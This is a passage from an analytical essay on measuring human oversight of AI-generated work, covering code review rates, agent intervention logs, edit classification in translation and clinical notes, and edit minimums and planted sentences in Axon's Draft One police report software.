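The spread of AI review tools is a better reason to think less human scrutiny was needed. The share of changes with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If a tool has already pointed out a missing check and the author has added it, the human reviewer may have nothing left to mention. Reviewers would then comment less, but errors would be just as likely to be caught. This would explain the whole decline only if the tools catch what people used to catch, which the researchers didn't measure.

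The team did look for signs of damage. Its model estimates that reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) grew 1.4 times per developer, compared with 1.8 times for all changes, so reverts became a smaller share of the total. That share should have risen if careless approval had let through many more bad changes. Developers also opened more bug fixes in the week after an AI-labelled change than after other changes, but new features increased by almost the same amount, so developers seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs.

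This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence about ordinary faults, because developers can't revert a faulty change until someone notices the fault, and they may repair it with a new change instead. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than any other kind of change. Some of those fixes may have been for old faults that developers finally had time to address. The classification of changes also relied partly on their titles, which AI tools write in a more regular format than people do. Without records from the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues can't say how many of the faults were new.

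Reviewers apparently didn't approve AI code with less scrutiny than other code. Among changes by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, those labelled as AI were about as likely as the others to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments. Whatever reduced reviewing seems to have affected all changes, which again fits overload. However, the labels weren't assigned at random, and developers may have used AI for a different kind of work.

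Many developers say that their reviews have become less thorough. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. 47% said this happened more often since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 19% said it happened less often. "They want an approval, they don't want a review," one interviewee said of colleagues in a rush.

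The same survey also gives some support to the more innocent explanation, since 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as whether the change solves the right problem. A reviewer who has stopped correcting variable names and started thinking about design might write fewer comments but catch more important errors. Only about 9% of the people invited responded, though, and those with strong complaints may have been more likely to respond.

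Reviewers may also have good reasons to spend less effort on some changes. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said the effort an AI-written change requires depends on factors such as its scope, its testing and whether a person will take responsibility for it afterwards. A small, well-tested change with a clear explanation can reasonably get a quick approval. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), also based on a survey of 239 practitioners, reports that most initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones but checked both in largely the same ways. Both surveys rely on what practitioners said they do, and they may be less diligent in practice.

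Overload seems the more likely explanation for the fall in comments at He and colleagues' company. It would be quite a coincidence if the number of changes that deserved a comment had stayed at about three per reviewer per month while the load doubled. But we can't tell from the records how many errors got through.

The share of changes without any human review limits how many errors colleagues could have caught, whatever their silent approvals meant, because they can't catch errors in changes they never look at. If errors were equally common in reviewed and unreviewed changes, colleagues could have caught at most 68% of them by the end of the period, down from 89%. The limit would be higher if the company let only its safest changes skip human review. Late in the period, it began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review, but the data don't show how well it chose them.

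### Who counts as the reviewer?

The developer who asked for an AI-written change and the colleague who approves it may both read it, but code review statistics usually cover only the colleague's review. This makes one alarming figure in the field hard to interpret.

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-assisted and ordinary changes in the same open-source projects over the same period. Of the merged changes that people made with an AI agent's help, 79.0% had no review or comment from any person other than the author, compared with 19.8% of merged changes made without AI.

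A third group consisted of changes that an AI agent had opened under its own bot account. Fewer than 2% of the merged ones had no human response. It seems unlikely that people watch an agent far less closely just because it uses a person's account, so much of the gap may come from how the researchers counted. A developer's comments count as outside review if they ask an agent for a change and the bot opens it, but if they open the same change themselves, their own reading doesn't count, however careful it was.

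Gao and colleagues suggest that people may use AI mostly for easy tasks, which need less review, but they did not test this. They also found that contributors who had written none of a project's existing code got the least feedback, though one would expect them to get the most. These newcomers got no outside response on 87% of their merged AI-assisted changes, compared with 61% for the half of contributors who owned the most code. Newcomers' AI-assisted changes took just over four hours to merge on average, while changes by newcomers who worked without AI took more than three and a half days.

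Maintainers may have been accepting strangers' AI code without comment, or some of those strangers may have been insiders. The researchers identified code owners from each project's history just before its first AI-assisted change, and they did not link usernames belonging to the same person. A maintainer with two usernames could therefore look like a newcomer who merges code without asking anyone.

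The contrast disappears when changes are counted differently, as in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which drew on the same public collection of AI-written changes. In projects with both AI-written and human-written changes, people reviewed about 30% of the AI-written ones and about 31% of the human-written ones. Unlike Gao and colleagues, Duma and colleagues counted changes from bot accounts and personal accounts together and used a different sample of human-written changes for comparison. Across all the projects they studied, 61% of the AI-written changes had no review from any human or machine.

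A written comment doesn't prove scrutiny either. In those shared projects, 26% of the human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% on human-written changes. The researchers sorted comments by keyword and put the rest into a category called human review, which includes remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

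AI can also write the comments. Newman and colleagues asked developers about using AI to review code. Of the 996 who answered, 23% had it post comments automatically and unaltered, and 13% posted its comments by hand without changing them. If those comments appear under the developer's name, a company that counts them as human reviews will overestimate how much code its people read.

### Comments per thousand lines

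Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, measured how many comments reviewers left per thousand lines of reviewed code changes at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. The rate was 3.96 in the first quarter of 2024. By June 2026, it was 1.82 for changes with no detected AI use and 1.44 for changes with detected AI use.

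The rate has roughly halved, but changes also got longer. The same data can be used to calculate comments per change:

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes with a human review | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

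Comments per change fell by about a quarter, so most of the fall in comments per line comes from longer changes. The per-line figure matters more if every extra line is another chance to make a mistake, because reviewers are then commenting less relative to the risk. But it exaggerates the problem if the extra lines are mostly padding or program-generated files, which the researchers included in their line counts.

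The two kinds of change also received almost the same number of comments each. The researchers could detect AI only from traces such as automatic signatures, and some tools leave none, so the changes with no detected AI certainly include some AI-written code. The similar comment counts therefore don't prove that reviewers treat AI code and human code alike.

The table leaves out 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, apparently with automation. Their share of merged changes rose from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026, and people reviewed only about 20% of their changes in June 2026, down from 49%. Part of that drop reflects new projects entering the data, since the June figure was 44% among projects that were active throughout. The share of all merged changes that had a human review fell from 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026 with these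 accounts included, but stayed at about 77% without them. An organisation that watched only its ordinary contributors would therefore miss the fall.

### Longer conversations about agents' code

One widely cited figure seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when reviewing AI-written code than when reviewing human-written code. They analysed 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects. Of these conversations, 6,519 began with a person commenting on an agent's code.

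Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so 11.8% more is about 1.97, or only one extra comment in every five conversations. The totals include the agents' own replies. In one example, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its work into a separate pull request. The agent offered to do so, then explained that it couldn't create pull requests, and the conversation ran to 16 turns. The reviewer clearly did more work, but the extra turns the researchers quote were about what the agent could do, not whether the code was right.

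The sample also consists entirely of conversations, so it leaves out changes that somebody approved silently or that nobody reviewed. Comments could therefore become much rarer while the remaining conversations got longer, which makes this result consistent with the falling comment rates. He and colleagues also found slightly more human comments on AI-labelled changes than on others, but no significant difference in the number of rounds of revision.

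Zhong and colleagues also found that when people reviewed human-written code, 47.6% of the conversations ended in a related change to the code straight after the human comments, compared with 17.5% for agents' code. About two thirds of the conversations about agents' code went on past that point, usually because the agent replied, and the agent could still have made the change later. The two percentages therefore don't compare final outcomes, and the lower one doesn't show that agents ignore what people tell them.

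### Approving and interrupting agents

When an agent works on a programmer's computer, the programmer may have to approve each command before it runs, or may let the agent run commands automatically and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Either arrangement produces a log, which an organisation could use to calculate how often people approve, refuse or intervene.

Suppose Carla and David each use an agent that attempts 1,000 actions, ten of which would do damage. Carla's agent asks permission each time, and she clicks "yes" 1,000 times without reading. David lets his agent act without asking but watches what it does. He interrupts 12 times, six times to stop a damaging action and six because he has changed his mind about the task. The log shows that Carla approved every action and David approved none, although only David prevented any damage.

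David scores higher than Carla on the intervention rate, at 1.2% against zero. But this measure has the same weakness as the edit rate. Another user who interrupts 12 times only to change the agent's formatting would also score 1.2%. And a rate of zero could mean that the agent made no mistakes or that the user was away.

Intervention rates also depend on the denominator. If a new version of an agent takes 100 steps to do a task that used to take 20, the intervention rate per step of a person who interrupts once per task falls from 5% to 1%, though they may be watching just as closely.

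Bodkin and colleagues write that OpenAI has reported how often agents needed human intervention, by estimated task length, and that Anthropic has published measurements of its ability to oversee agents and intervene in their work. According to the review, both companies present interventions as a measure of how well the agents perform, not as evidence that staff inspected or understood the work. Fewer interventions are good news for a developer that wants to show its agents are improving, and hospitals face the same conflict over edit rates.

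Anthropic also reported that in August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that the AI completes most of a task while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues object that a person could do all of this without understanding the work, and propose comprehension audits to test whether staff understand it. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Someone in his position could intervene often, for example whenever a test fails or a result looks odd, but never catch an error that produces a normal-looking result.

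Intervention rates can still set the same kind of upper limit as edit rates. If an audit finds ten damaging actions and the user intervened only three times, the user stopped or reversed at most three of them. With a reliable agent, however, a user who interrupts mainly to change the plan will easily intervene more often than the agent does damage, and the limit then can't rule out that the user stopped or reversed every damaging action.

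Interruptions have one practical advantage over edits, because people often tell the agent why they stopped it. An auditor can read those messages to distinguish corrections of errors ("that's the wrong database") from style preferences ("use shorter names"), which is difficult to do from a count. But the auditor can't use them to learn why nobody interrupted the other sessions.

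## Does the kind of edit say more than the amount?

People who edit an AI draft rarely explain their changes, whereas people who interrupt an AI agent often say why. To find out which edits corrected errors, someone has to compare the draft and the final text with whatever both should match. Translation researchers have done this word by word.

### Necessary or unnecessary, correct or harmful

In *Post-editing quality*, Koponen and Salmi (2017) examined every word that five Finnish translation students had changed in a machine translation. They assessed whether the sentence needed the change to be accurate, grammatical or understandable, and whether the new text was correct.

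The answers sort edits into four kinds. The examples below come from the blood pressure message, where the patient's dose is 20 mg once daily in the draft but 10 mg in the treatment plan.

| | New text is correct | New text is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Draft had an error | "20 mg" becomes "10 mg" | "20 mg" becomes "15 mg" |
| Draft had no error | "Hello Maria" becomes "Dear Ms Lopez" | "once daily" becomes "twice daily" |

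Changing the greeting is a preference edit. The other three each change one word, so they have the same edit rate, but one fixes the dose, one fails to fix it and one adds a new mistake.

The students' text was a 385-word BBC page about sending in news and pictures. Their instructions were to keep as much of the machine's wording as possible and to correct only meaning and language. Across the five versions, they edited 679 of 1,715 words. Of those edits, 377 (56%) correctly fixed an error and 235 (35%) were correct but unnecessary. Another 20 tried to fix an error and failed, 36 put an error into text that had been right, and 11 mixed necessary and unnecessary changes. Counting the edits that introduced errors, about four in ten were unnecessary, despite the instructions.

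In this small group of five students, the one who edited the most, changing 50% of the words, also introduced the most new errors. The student who edited the least, at 26%, was responsible for more than half of the necessary changes the group missed. According to the published counts, that student correctly fixed at most 74% of the words that needed changing, while the other four together fixed about 90%.

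Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin (2019), in *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections*, extended the experiment to 33 students and three translation systems. Each student edited nine sentences from each system.

| | Rule-based system | Neural system | Statistical system |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 1,972 | 1,667 | 1,499 |
| Necessary and correct | 667 (34%) | 992 (60%) | 1,009 (67%) |
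| Unnecessary but correct | 1,200 (61%) | 576 (35%) | 393 (26%) |
| Necessary but wrong | 41 | 52 | 60 |
| Unnecessary and wrong | 64 | 47 | 37 |
| Errors left unedited | 80 | 49 | 56 |
| Share of errors corrected | 85% | 91% | 90% |

(The last row divides the correct fixes by all the words that needed fixing. It is approximate, because the unedited errors include some that students caused by changing another part of the sentence.)

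The rule-based translation got the most edits but the fewest real corrections, and the students missed a larger share of its errors. Most of the extra edits concerned the word "you". Finnish has singular and plural forms of "you", and usually drops pronouns that English needs. The rule-based system always chose the plural and kept nearly all the pronouns, so students changed them to the singular or deleted them.

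Koponen and colleagues counted these edits as unnecessary because the students had instructions to leave style alone. But the experiment probably caused some of them, because each student's text combined output from three systems that addressed the reader differently. A publisher would probably have wanted one form of address throughout, so whether an edit is necessary depends on the standard the text has to meet. A 2018 classification by the translation researcher Robin allows for this by placing optional changes, which follow convention or help the reader, between compulsory corrections and pointless changes of taste.

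### What clinicians change in AI-drafted notes

Edits to clinical notes are harder to sort this way, because researchers often have no recording to compare them with. Guo and colleagues sorted them by subject instead. They took 200 notes edited by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties at the University of California, Irvine, and grouped 1,804 word-level changes into 713 passages of one or more sentences. Eight coders then labelled each passage with every subject its edits concerned.

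| Subject of the edit | Share of passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Names and other personal details | 8.8% |
| Lay or medical wording | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Empathy or politeness | 3.1% |

Edits to clinical content far outnumber edits to style, but this doesn't establish that clinicians check facts, because the labels describe what an edit was about, not whether the draft was wrong. For example, one doctor changed "cramping" to "cramping at night". The AI may have left out something the patient said, or the doctor may have known it from an earlier visit. Guo and colleagues had no audio and did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct, so we can't tell from their study how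 many of the 713 passages contain a corrected fact.

The labels probably also undercount style edits. The team describes reorganising and condensing, such as turning paragraphs into bullet lists, as one of five broad patterns in the edits, but none of the 11 labels covers it. If a doctor shortened a rambling sentence about a blood test, the coders may have counted it as an edit about tests. But changing "due to" to "likely due to" counts as language and style, although it could affect how the next doctor treats the patient.

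Counting changes in medical terms doesn't show whether clinicians corrected errors in a draft. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) reports that 28 heavy editors, 13.5% of the clinicians, removed an average of 133 lay terms and 142 clinical terms. The 175 moderate editors removed an average of about 17 lay terms and 19 clinical terms. If the heavy editors had mainly been translating lay language into medical language, the number of clinical terms should have risen. They were more likely cutting or restructuring whole sections, which could be useful without correcting any errors.

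*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) uses notes from 30,000 visits in which a commercial AI scribe wrote the draft. It gives a rough estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one clinical edit that nothing in the AI's input supported. Such edits aren't necessarily wrong, since a doctor may add something she saw during the examination but never said aloud. An addition like this shows that she contributed to the note, but not that she checked the rest of it.

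The text of an edit is often not enough to classify it, as clinicians' own explanations show. In interviews with 30 clinicians for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, 17 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record, 25 mentioned billing, coding or legal requirements, and 26 mentioned making notes more professional or quicker to review. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection. Others complained that the AI turned their spoken doubts into firm diagnoses. So a clinician who adds "likely" could be guarding against legal risk or correcting the AI's error.

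### Do people edit differently if they know AI wrote the text?

Editing also depends on where people think a text came from. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 297 people with a computer science background, who each edited three abstracts of published papers. Some got the original abstracts and others got versions by GPT-4o, and only half of each group knew the source. The researchers picked one of each participant's abstracts at random and paid a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted it. The table shows the average number of characters edited.

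| | Editors did not know the source | Editors knew the source |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written abstract | 310 | 248 |
| AI-written abstract | 245 | 210 |

People who weren't told who wrote their abstract edited about 63 fewer characters when it was AI-written, according to the team's regression. The difference must therefore come from the text itself or from their guesses about who wrote it. They rated the AI abstracts as slightly more readable, and people edited less when they found an abstract readable. Participants with doctorates, however, edited the AI abstracts more.

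The human-written abstracts give the clearest evidence that people's beliefs about who wrote a text affect how much they edit it. Participants who knew that these abstracts were written by a person edited 62 fewer characters than participants who edited the same abstracts without knowing the source. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the informed participants were deferring to the original authors.

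People also edited AI-written abstracts less when they knew the source, by 35 characters, but that drop was not statistically significant. The paper's conclusion is wrong that these abstracts were edited more extensively when people knew the source. The two drops differ by only about 28 characters, well within the range of chance, so the experiment doesn't show that people react differently to "human" and "AI" labels.

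The researchers planted no errors in the abstracts, so these figures can't show whether knowing the source made anyone more careful. Reviewers in each of the four groups accepted between 71% and 77% of the abstracts. The group that edited least had the highest acceptance rate, but the differences weren't significant.

*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses the keystroke logs from the same experiment to examine what kinds of edits people made. The researchers split the logs into 3,941 bursts of editing, starting a new burst when the editor paused for more than two seconds or moved to another part of the text. An algorithm grouped similar bursts into 16 clusters, which they named by hand and sorted into four families: expansion, pruning, substitution and restructuring.

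Among editors with at least a master's degree, those who knew that AI had written the abstract restructured whole sentences less, by 16.1 percentage points, and substituted words and phrases more, by 18.8 points. Knowing that a person had written the abstract had roughly the opposite effect. Less educated editors showed no such pattern.

Da Silva and colleagues attribute the shift to a stigma against AI text, but the editors may also have assumed that AI text needs different words more than a different structure. The finding is less solid than the count of 3,941 bursts makes it look, because each of the four groups probably had fewer than 30 people with a master's degree or higher. The shift did not necessarily make the editing worse. On the team's measures of writing quality, substitution improved weak passages the most, while restructuring had a relatively small effect.

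If a clinic starts labelling its drafts as AI-generated, the amount and kind of editing could therefore change even if the drafts contain the same errors as before. Labels also complicate comparisons between edits to AI drafts and edits to colleagues' drafts, so a fair comparison would hide the source of both. In the abstract experiment, the gap in editing between human and AI text was 65 characters when editors didn't know the source and 37 when they did.

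### Can a language model sort the edits?

Sorting edits by hand is slow. For one part of their study, Jeong and colleagues asked nurse practitioners to classify edits to hospital summaries. Making 75 judgments took 22.5 hours, or 18 minutes each.

The team therefore built an automatic tagger with GPT-5.5. The tagger receives the draft, the edited version and the records the drafting model used. It splits the changes into the smallest pieces that serve a single purpose, then labels each piece by whether it changes clinical content, whether the records support any such change, and whether it is a general improvement or a personal preference.

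Jeong and colleagues wanted to select edits for training AI models, but a hospital could also use a similar tagger to measure oversight. Researchers check such a tagger by having people classify a random sample of the same edits and comparing their answers with the tagger's.

| Question | Tagger agreed with experts | Experts agreed unanimously |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical content or not? | 75% | 84% |
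| Supported by the records or not? | 78% | 63% |
| General or personal? | 52% | 64% |

A coin toss would match the experts half the time on any of these questions, so the tagger is practically useless for identifying personal preferences. The 75% comes from only 24 edits, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 88%. The edits were also simulated by having GPT-5.5 rewrite the drafts to match summaries by real doctors, so the tagger may do worse on edits by clinicians in a hurry.

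When corrections are rare, even a fairly accurate tagger can greatly overstate how common they are. Suppose that 50 of a clinic's 1,000 edits correct a consequential error, and that the tagger is right about 78% of the corrections and 78% of the other edits. It will flag 39 of the 50 corrections, but also 209 of the other 950 edits. The clinic will believe that about 25% of its edits correct consequential errors, when the true figure is 5%.

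If the clinic knows how often the tagger flags real corrections (its hit rate) and other edits (its false-alarm rate), it can adjust for this:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (24.8% − 22%) ÷ (78% − 22%), or 5%. But the result is sensitive to small mistakes. If the clinic thinks the false-alarm rate is 20% rather than 22%, it gets 8.3%.

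A single agreement figure can also hide the opposite problem. Seegmiller and colleagues tested several models that match content in a draft to content in a clinician's reply. One model's labels agreed with the human annotations 74% of the time, but it found only 7% of the real matches because it almost always predicted no match. The model they chose, which they trained on 450 examples, reached 96%.

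Human coders can also agree by chance. If two coders each apply the "certainty" label to a random 4% of passages, they will agree on 92% of passages without having read any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders labelling at random would score about 0, and perfect agreement scores 1. The eight coders who labelled the Irvine notes averaged 0.568 before they discussed their differences, a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The Finnish raters agreed on whether the new text was correct in 95% of edits, and on whether the change was necessary in 90%, though those figures don't correct for chance agreement.

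When many people edit the same text, researchers can also compare their choices. Only one of the 33 Finnish students replaced a word for "how" with a synonym, which was clearly a matter of taste. But in some places nearly all the students made an unnecessary change, so a common edit isn't always necessary. Most clinics can't make this comparison because they have only one reviewer for each draft.

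### Errors that nobody touched

Sorting edits by kind covers only the changes a reviewer made, so it can't find an error the reviewer left in place or missing advice that nobody added. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, even perfect sorting would have revealed harmless changes to the ketoacidosis draft but not the dangerous error that most physicians left in it. Koponen and Salmi could count missed errors only because they also checked the words the students hadn't edited.

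Sorting the edits removes those made for preference, which leaves the share of drafts in which the reviewer corrected an error. If an audit also supplies the error rate, the clinic can divide that share by the error rate to get the catch rate, rather than just an upper limit on it. For example, if 5% of drafts contain a serious error and reviewers corrected a serious error in 2% of drafts, the catch rate is 40%, even if reviewers edited 85% of the drafts.

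In an invented example, Elena and Farid split 100 drafts of 40 words each evenly and make one edit per draft. Ten drafts in each set contain a wrong dose, and changing a dose takes one word. Elena's other edits average two words, and Farid's average 12.

| | Elena | Farid | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose corrected | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Wrong dose replaced with another wrong dose | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless preference edit | 41 | 45 | 86 |
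| New error put into a correct draft | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total edits** | **50** | **50** | **100** |
| Words changed | 91 (5%) | 567 (28%) | 658 (16%) |
| Wrong doses left untouched | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Drafts sent with an error | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Farid changes six times as much text as Elena but corrects two errors, while she corrects nine. He also introduces two new errors, so he sends out as many faulty drafts as he received. Sorting the edits by kind would reveal most of this, but not the seven wrong doses he left unchanged. If his manager didn't know about those seven, she could reasonably assume that Farid corrected few errors because his drafts contained few.

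## What happens when a minimum amount of editing is required or paid for?

Some police software can stop an officer from filing an AI-drafted report until the officer has changed a set percentage of its words. In the invented clinic, a 10% minimum would favor the reviewer who missed more errors. Elena corrected nine out of ten wrong doses but changed only 5% of her text, so most of her drafts would fail. Farid corrected two out of ten but changed 28% of his text, so most of his drafts would pass.

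The rule is an optional setting in Draft One, a program sold by Axon, the largest supplier of police body cameras in the United States. Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a narrative for the officer to check, complete and sign. It doesn't use the video, so the draft can't include anything the officer saw unless somebody said it aloud or the officer supplied it.

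### How the minimum works

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) lists possible editing minimums of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the draft's words. A police department can enforce the minimum, so that the officer can't submit the report or copy the text until they reach it. It can instead make the minimum advisory, so that the officer sees a pop-up window explaining the recommended amount but can carry on.

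Moving or deleting words counts as a change. Draft One leaves blanks for missing details, and text the officer types into a blank counts, but removing the blank's original wording does not. If the department has set the software to plant absurd sentences in the draft, removing those doesn't count either. These exclusions make sense because officers could otherwise reach the minimum just by deleting the blanks' wording and the planted sentences.

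A standard draft is 300 to 500 words. Suppose a 400-word draft wrongly states that a suspect was holding a knife, and the department enforces a minimum edit of 20%, or 80 words. The table shows what four officers might do, assuming the software counts every moved word as an edit.

| What the officer does | Words changed | 20% minimum | Knife claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches the footage and corrects the knife sentence | 5 (1.25%) | Fails | Right |
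| Moves an 80-word paragraph | 80 (20%) | Passes | Wrong |
| Deletes an accurate 80-word witness statement | 80 (20%) | Passes | Wrong |
| Types 80 words of accurate observations into the blanks | 80 (20%) | Passes | Wrong |

The first officer would not meet even the 10% minimum. The last officer has improved the report and done what Axon asks, but hasn't checked the most important fact.

*How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes an exercise in which Carnegie Mellon University researchers asked experienced officers to correct reports containing invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers knew their job was to make corrections, but they still missed many of the problems, including serious ones such as a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The memo doesn't give the share of errors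 they caught, and the officers had no training in editing AI text, so they might do better with practice.

### Squirrels, blanks and signatures

The absurd sentences in Axon's drafts are meant to show that the officer has read the draft. In one of Axon's examples, a spy network turns out to be "a group of highly trained squirrels", and in another, a criminal walks the plank in a community pool. The sentences don't appear in the preview, only after the officer inserts the draft into the report. The officer can't submit the report until they are removed.

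An officer who removes the squirrels has at least looked at that part of the text, so planting them makes it harder to sign a completely unread report. But anybody can spot the squirrels as an error in a shoplifting report without watching the footage or remembering the incident. Officers may also learn to skim for nonsense. FAS's memo raises a similar doubt, that the planted errors are unlike the ones AI tends to make, and suggests testing officers with realistic errors instead.

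Real AI errors are occasionally just as silly. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) recounts how an AI program wrote that an officer in Heber City had become a frog, because the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Draft One's check might not stop a report like that, since it looks for the sentences the software planted. If a crime drama had been playing instead, the mistake could have been much more believable.

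The blanks, by contrast, could help with omissions, which are easy to overlook when editing a fluent draft. Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* includes a sample traffic-stop report with a blank for the "justification for issuing a warning instead of a citation". The software displays an error message if an officer tries to submit a report with a blank still in it. However, blanks appear only where the software detects that something is missing. It won't leave one beside the knife, because the model treats that sentence as complete. Officers can also delete a blank without answering it, or fill it in incorrectly from memory.

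Finally, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail and would testify to its accuracy. Signing makes the officer responsible for the report, which could encourage care, but a careless officer can sign it too. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Axon told a Colorado police department about a bug that had let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times.

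### When the draft was right

An enforced minimum applies even when a draft is accurate and complete. If an officer's draft has 400 words and the minimum is 20%, she must either change 80 words that were fine or discard the draft and write the report herself.

Rewording correct text can introduce errors. In the larger Finnish post-editing experiment, between 5% and 9% of the students' unnecessary edits, depending on the translation system, made correct text wrong. Police officers writing in their own language would presumably make fewer mistakes, but even a small, unnecessary rewording can change a police report's account of who did what.

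Details that officers add before generating a draft also don't count toward the minimum. Officers can type or dictate what the audio missed, and Axon tells them this will save time because the draft will need fewer revisions. But if an officer dictates 80 words about a broken window and a smell of alcohol, the software works them into the draft, and she still has to make all the required changes. If she had typed the same 80 words into the blanks afterwards, she would have met the 20% minimum.

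Officers have good reason to prepare their own material before AI drafts a report. In the Just Science podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), criminologist and former police officer Ian Adams calls writing "the act of thinking" and expects officers who only review reports to remember less about the incident later. He recommends that officers start with their own notes, outline or dictation, let the AI turn these into prose, and then read and edit every sentence. Unfortunately, Draft One's minimum counts only the last step.

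Adams's argument gives some support to required editing. The draft comes from audio, so it will often lack something the officer saw, such as a suspect's sweating or a driver's bloodshot eyes. An officer who adds 40 words about such things meets a 10% minimum on a 400-word draft without padding. A low minimum therefore usually adds little work for a careful officer, and it might make a careless one look at the text for a minute or two. The argument is much weaker when the report covers a routine traffic stop with nothing to add, or when the minimum is 40%, which would require 160 changed words however good the draft was.

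No one appears to have published a test of whether any of the four minimums makes officers catch more errors. The closest evidence is about safeguards that direct people's attention to errors. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report that was either accurate or partly false. The false reports damaged people's memory of the incident, but actively monitoring for errors and watching the body-camera footage each largely reduced the damage.

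That matters for edit quotas because an officer who comes to remember a false detail from the draft as true could edit the report heavily and in good faith, yet still leave it in. But Spearing and colleagues measured memory and perceptions rather than corrections, so their results don't show how many errors an officer would fix under either safeguard.

### The dispute over first drafts

A department needs the original draft to see what officers change. In July 2025, EFF reported that Draft One didn't save it. When an officer copied the text into another company's records system and closed the browser tab, the draft disappeared. The police department in Lafayette, Indiana, which Axon had promoted as a customer, told EFF that it couldn't list which of its reports had started as AI drafts.

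An Axon product manager told a roundtable that not storing the draft was "by design", because the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and attorneys' offices. Another Axon employee pointed out that an officer using a word processor doesn't have to save every version. In a statement quoted in *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon similarly argued that police have long saved only the final, approved report.

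The comparison with a word processor works poorly for the AI's first version, which the officer didn't write and had a duty to check, though it is reasonable for the officer's own half-finished sentences. EFF argues that the AI draft and the edited report should count as two records because they come from two parties. In its later review of the year, EFF also warns that an officer whose testimony contradicts the report could blame the AI, and nobody would have the draft to disprove it.

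An early version of California's SB 524 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 524*, 2025) would have required agencies to keep every draft, and the software to keep every change a person made to the AI's text. The final law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, is narrower. It requires an agency to keep the first draft, defined as the version produced solely by AI, for as long as it keeps the official report. The agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage it used. FAS's memo describes this as an audit trail of subsequent changes, but the final law dropped that requirement.

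Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)* records that the governor signed the bill on 10 October 2025 and that it took effect on 1 January 2026. Despite the cuts, the law preserves the two texts needed to calculate an edit rate. An auditor with both texts can also see whether an error was in the AI's draft or was added later, although a supervisor's correction may look like the officer's own.

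Axon has since added a setting that keeps the original drafts, which its guide scheduled for release in December 2025. The setting is off by default because, Axon says, departments should update their policies before they start storing drafts automatically. A Californian department that uses Draft One will have to turn it on or keep the drafts in some other way. The saved version is the one officers see in the preview, before the software inserts any deliberately absurd sentences, so deleting those sentences doesn't inflate the edit rate.

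Departments can also choose to delete each draft along with the footage it came from. Axon warns against this if a department's rules require reports to be kept longer than evidence. Even if the draft were kept, auditors without the footage could see that an officer had changed "left hand" to "right hand" but might have no way of knowing which was correct.

### Has anyone compared the drafts with the reports?

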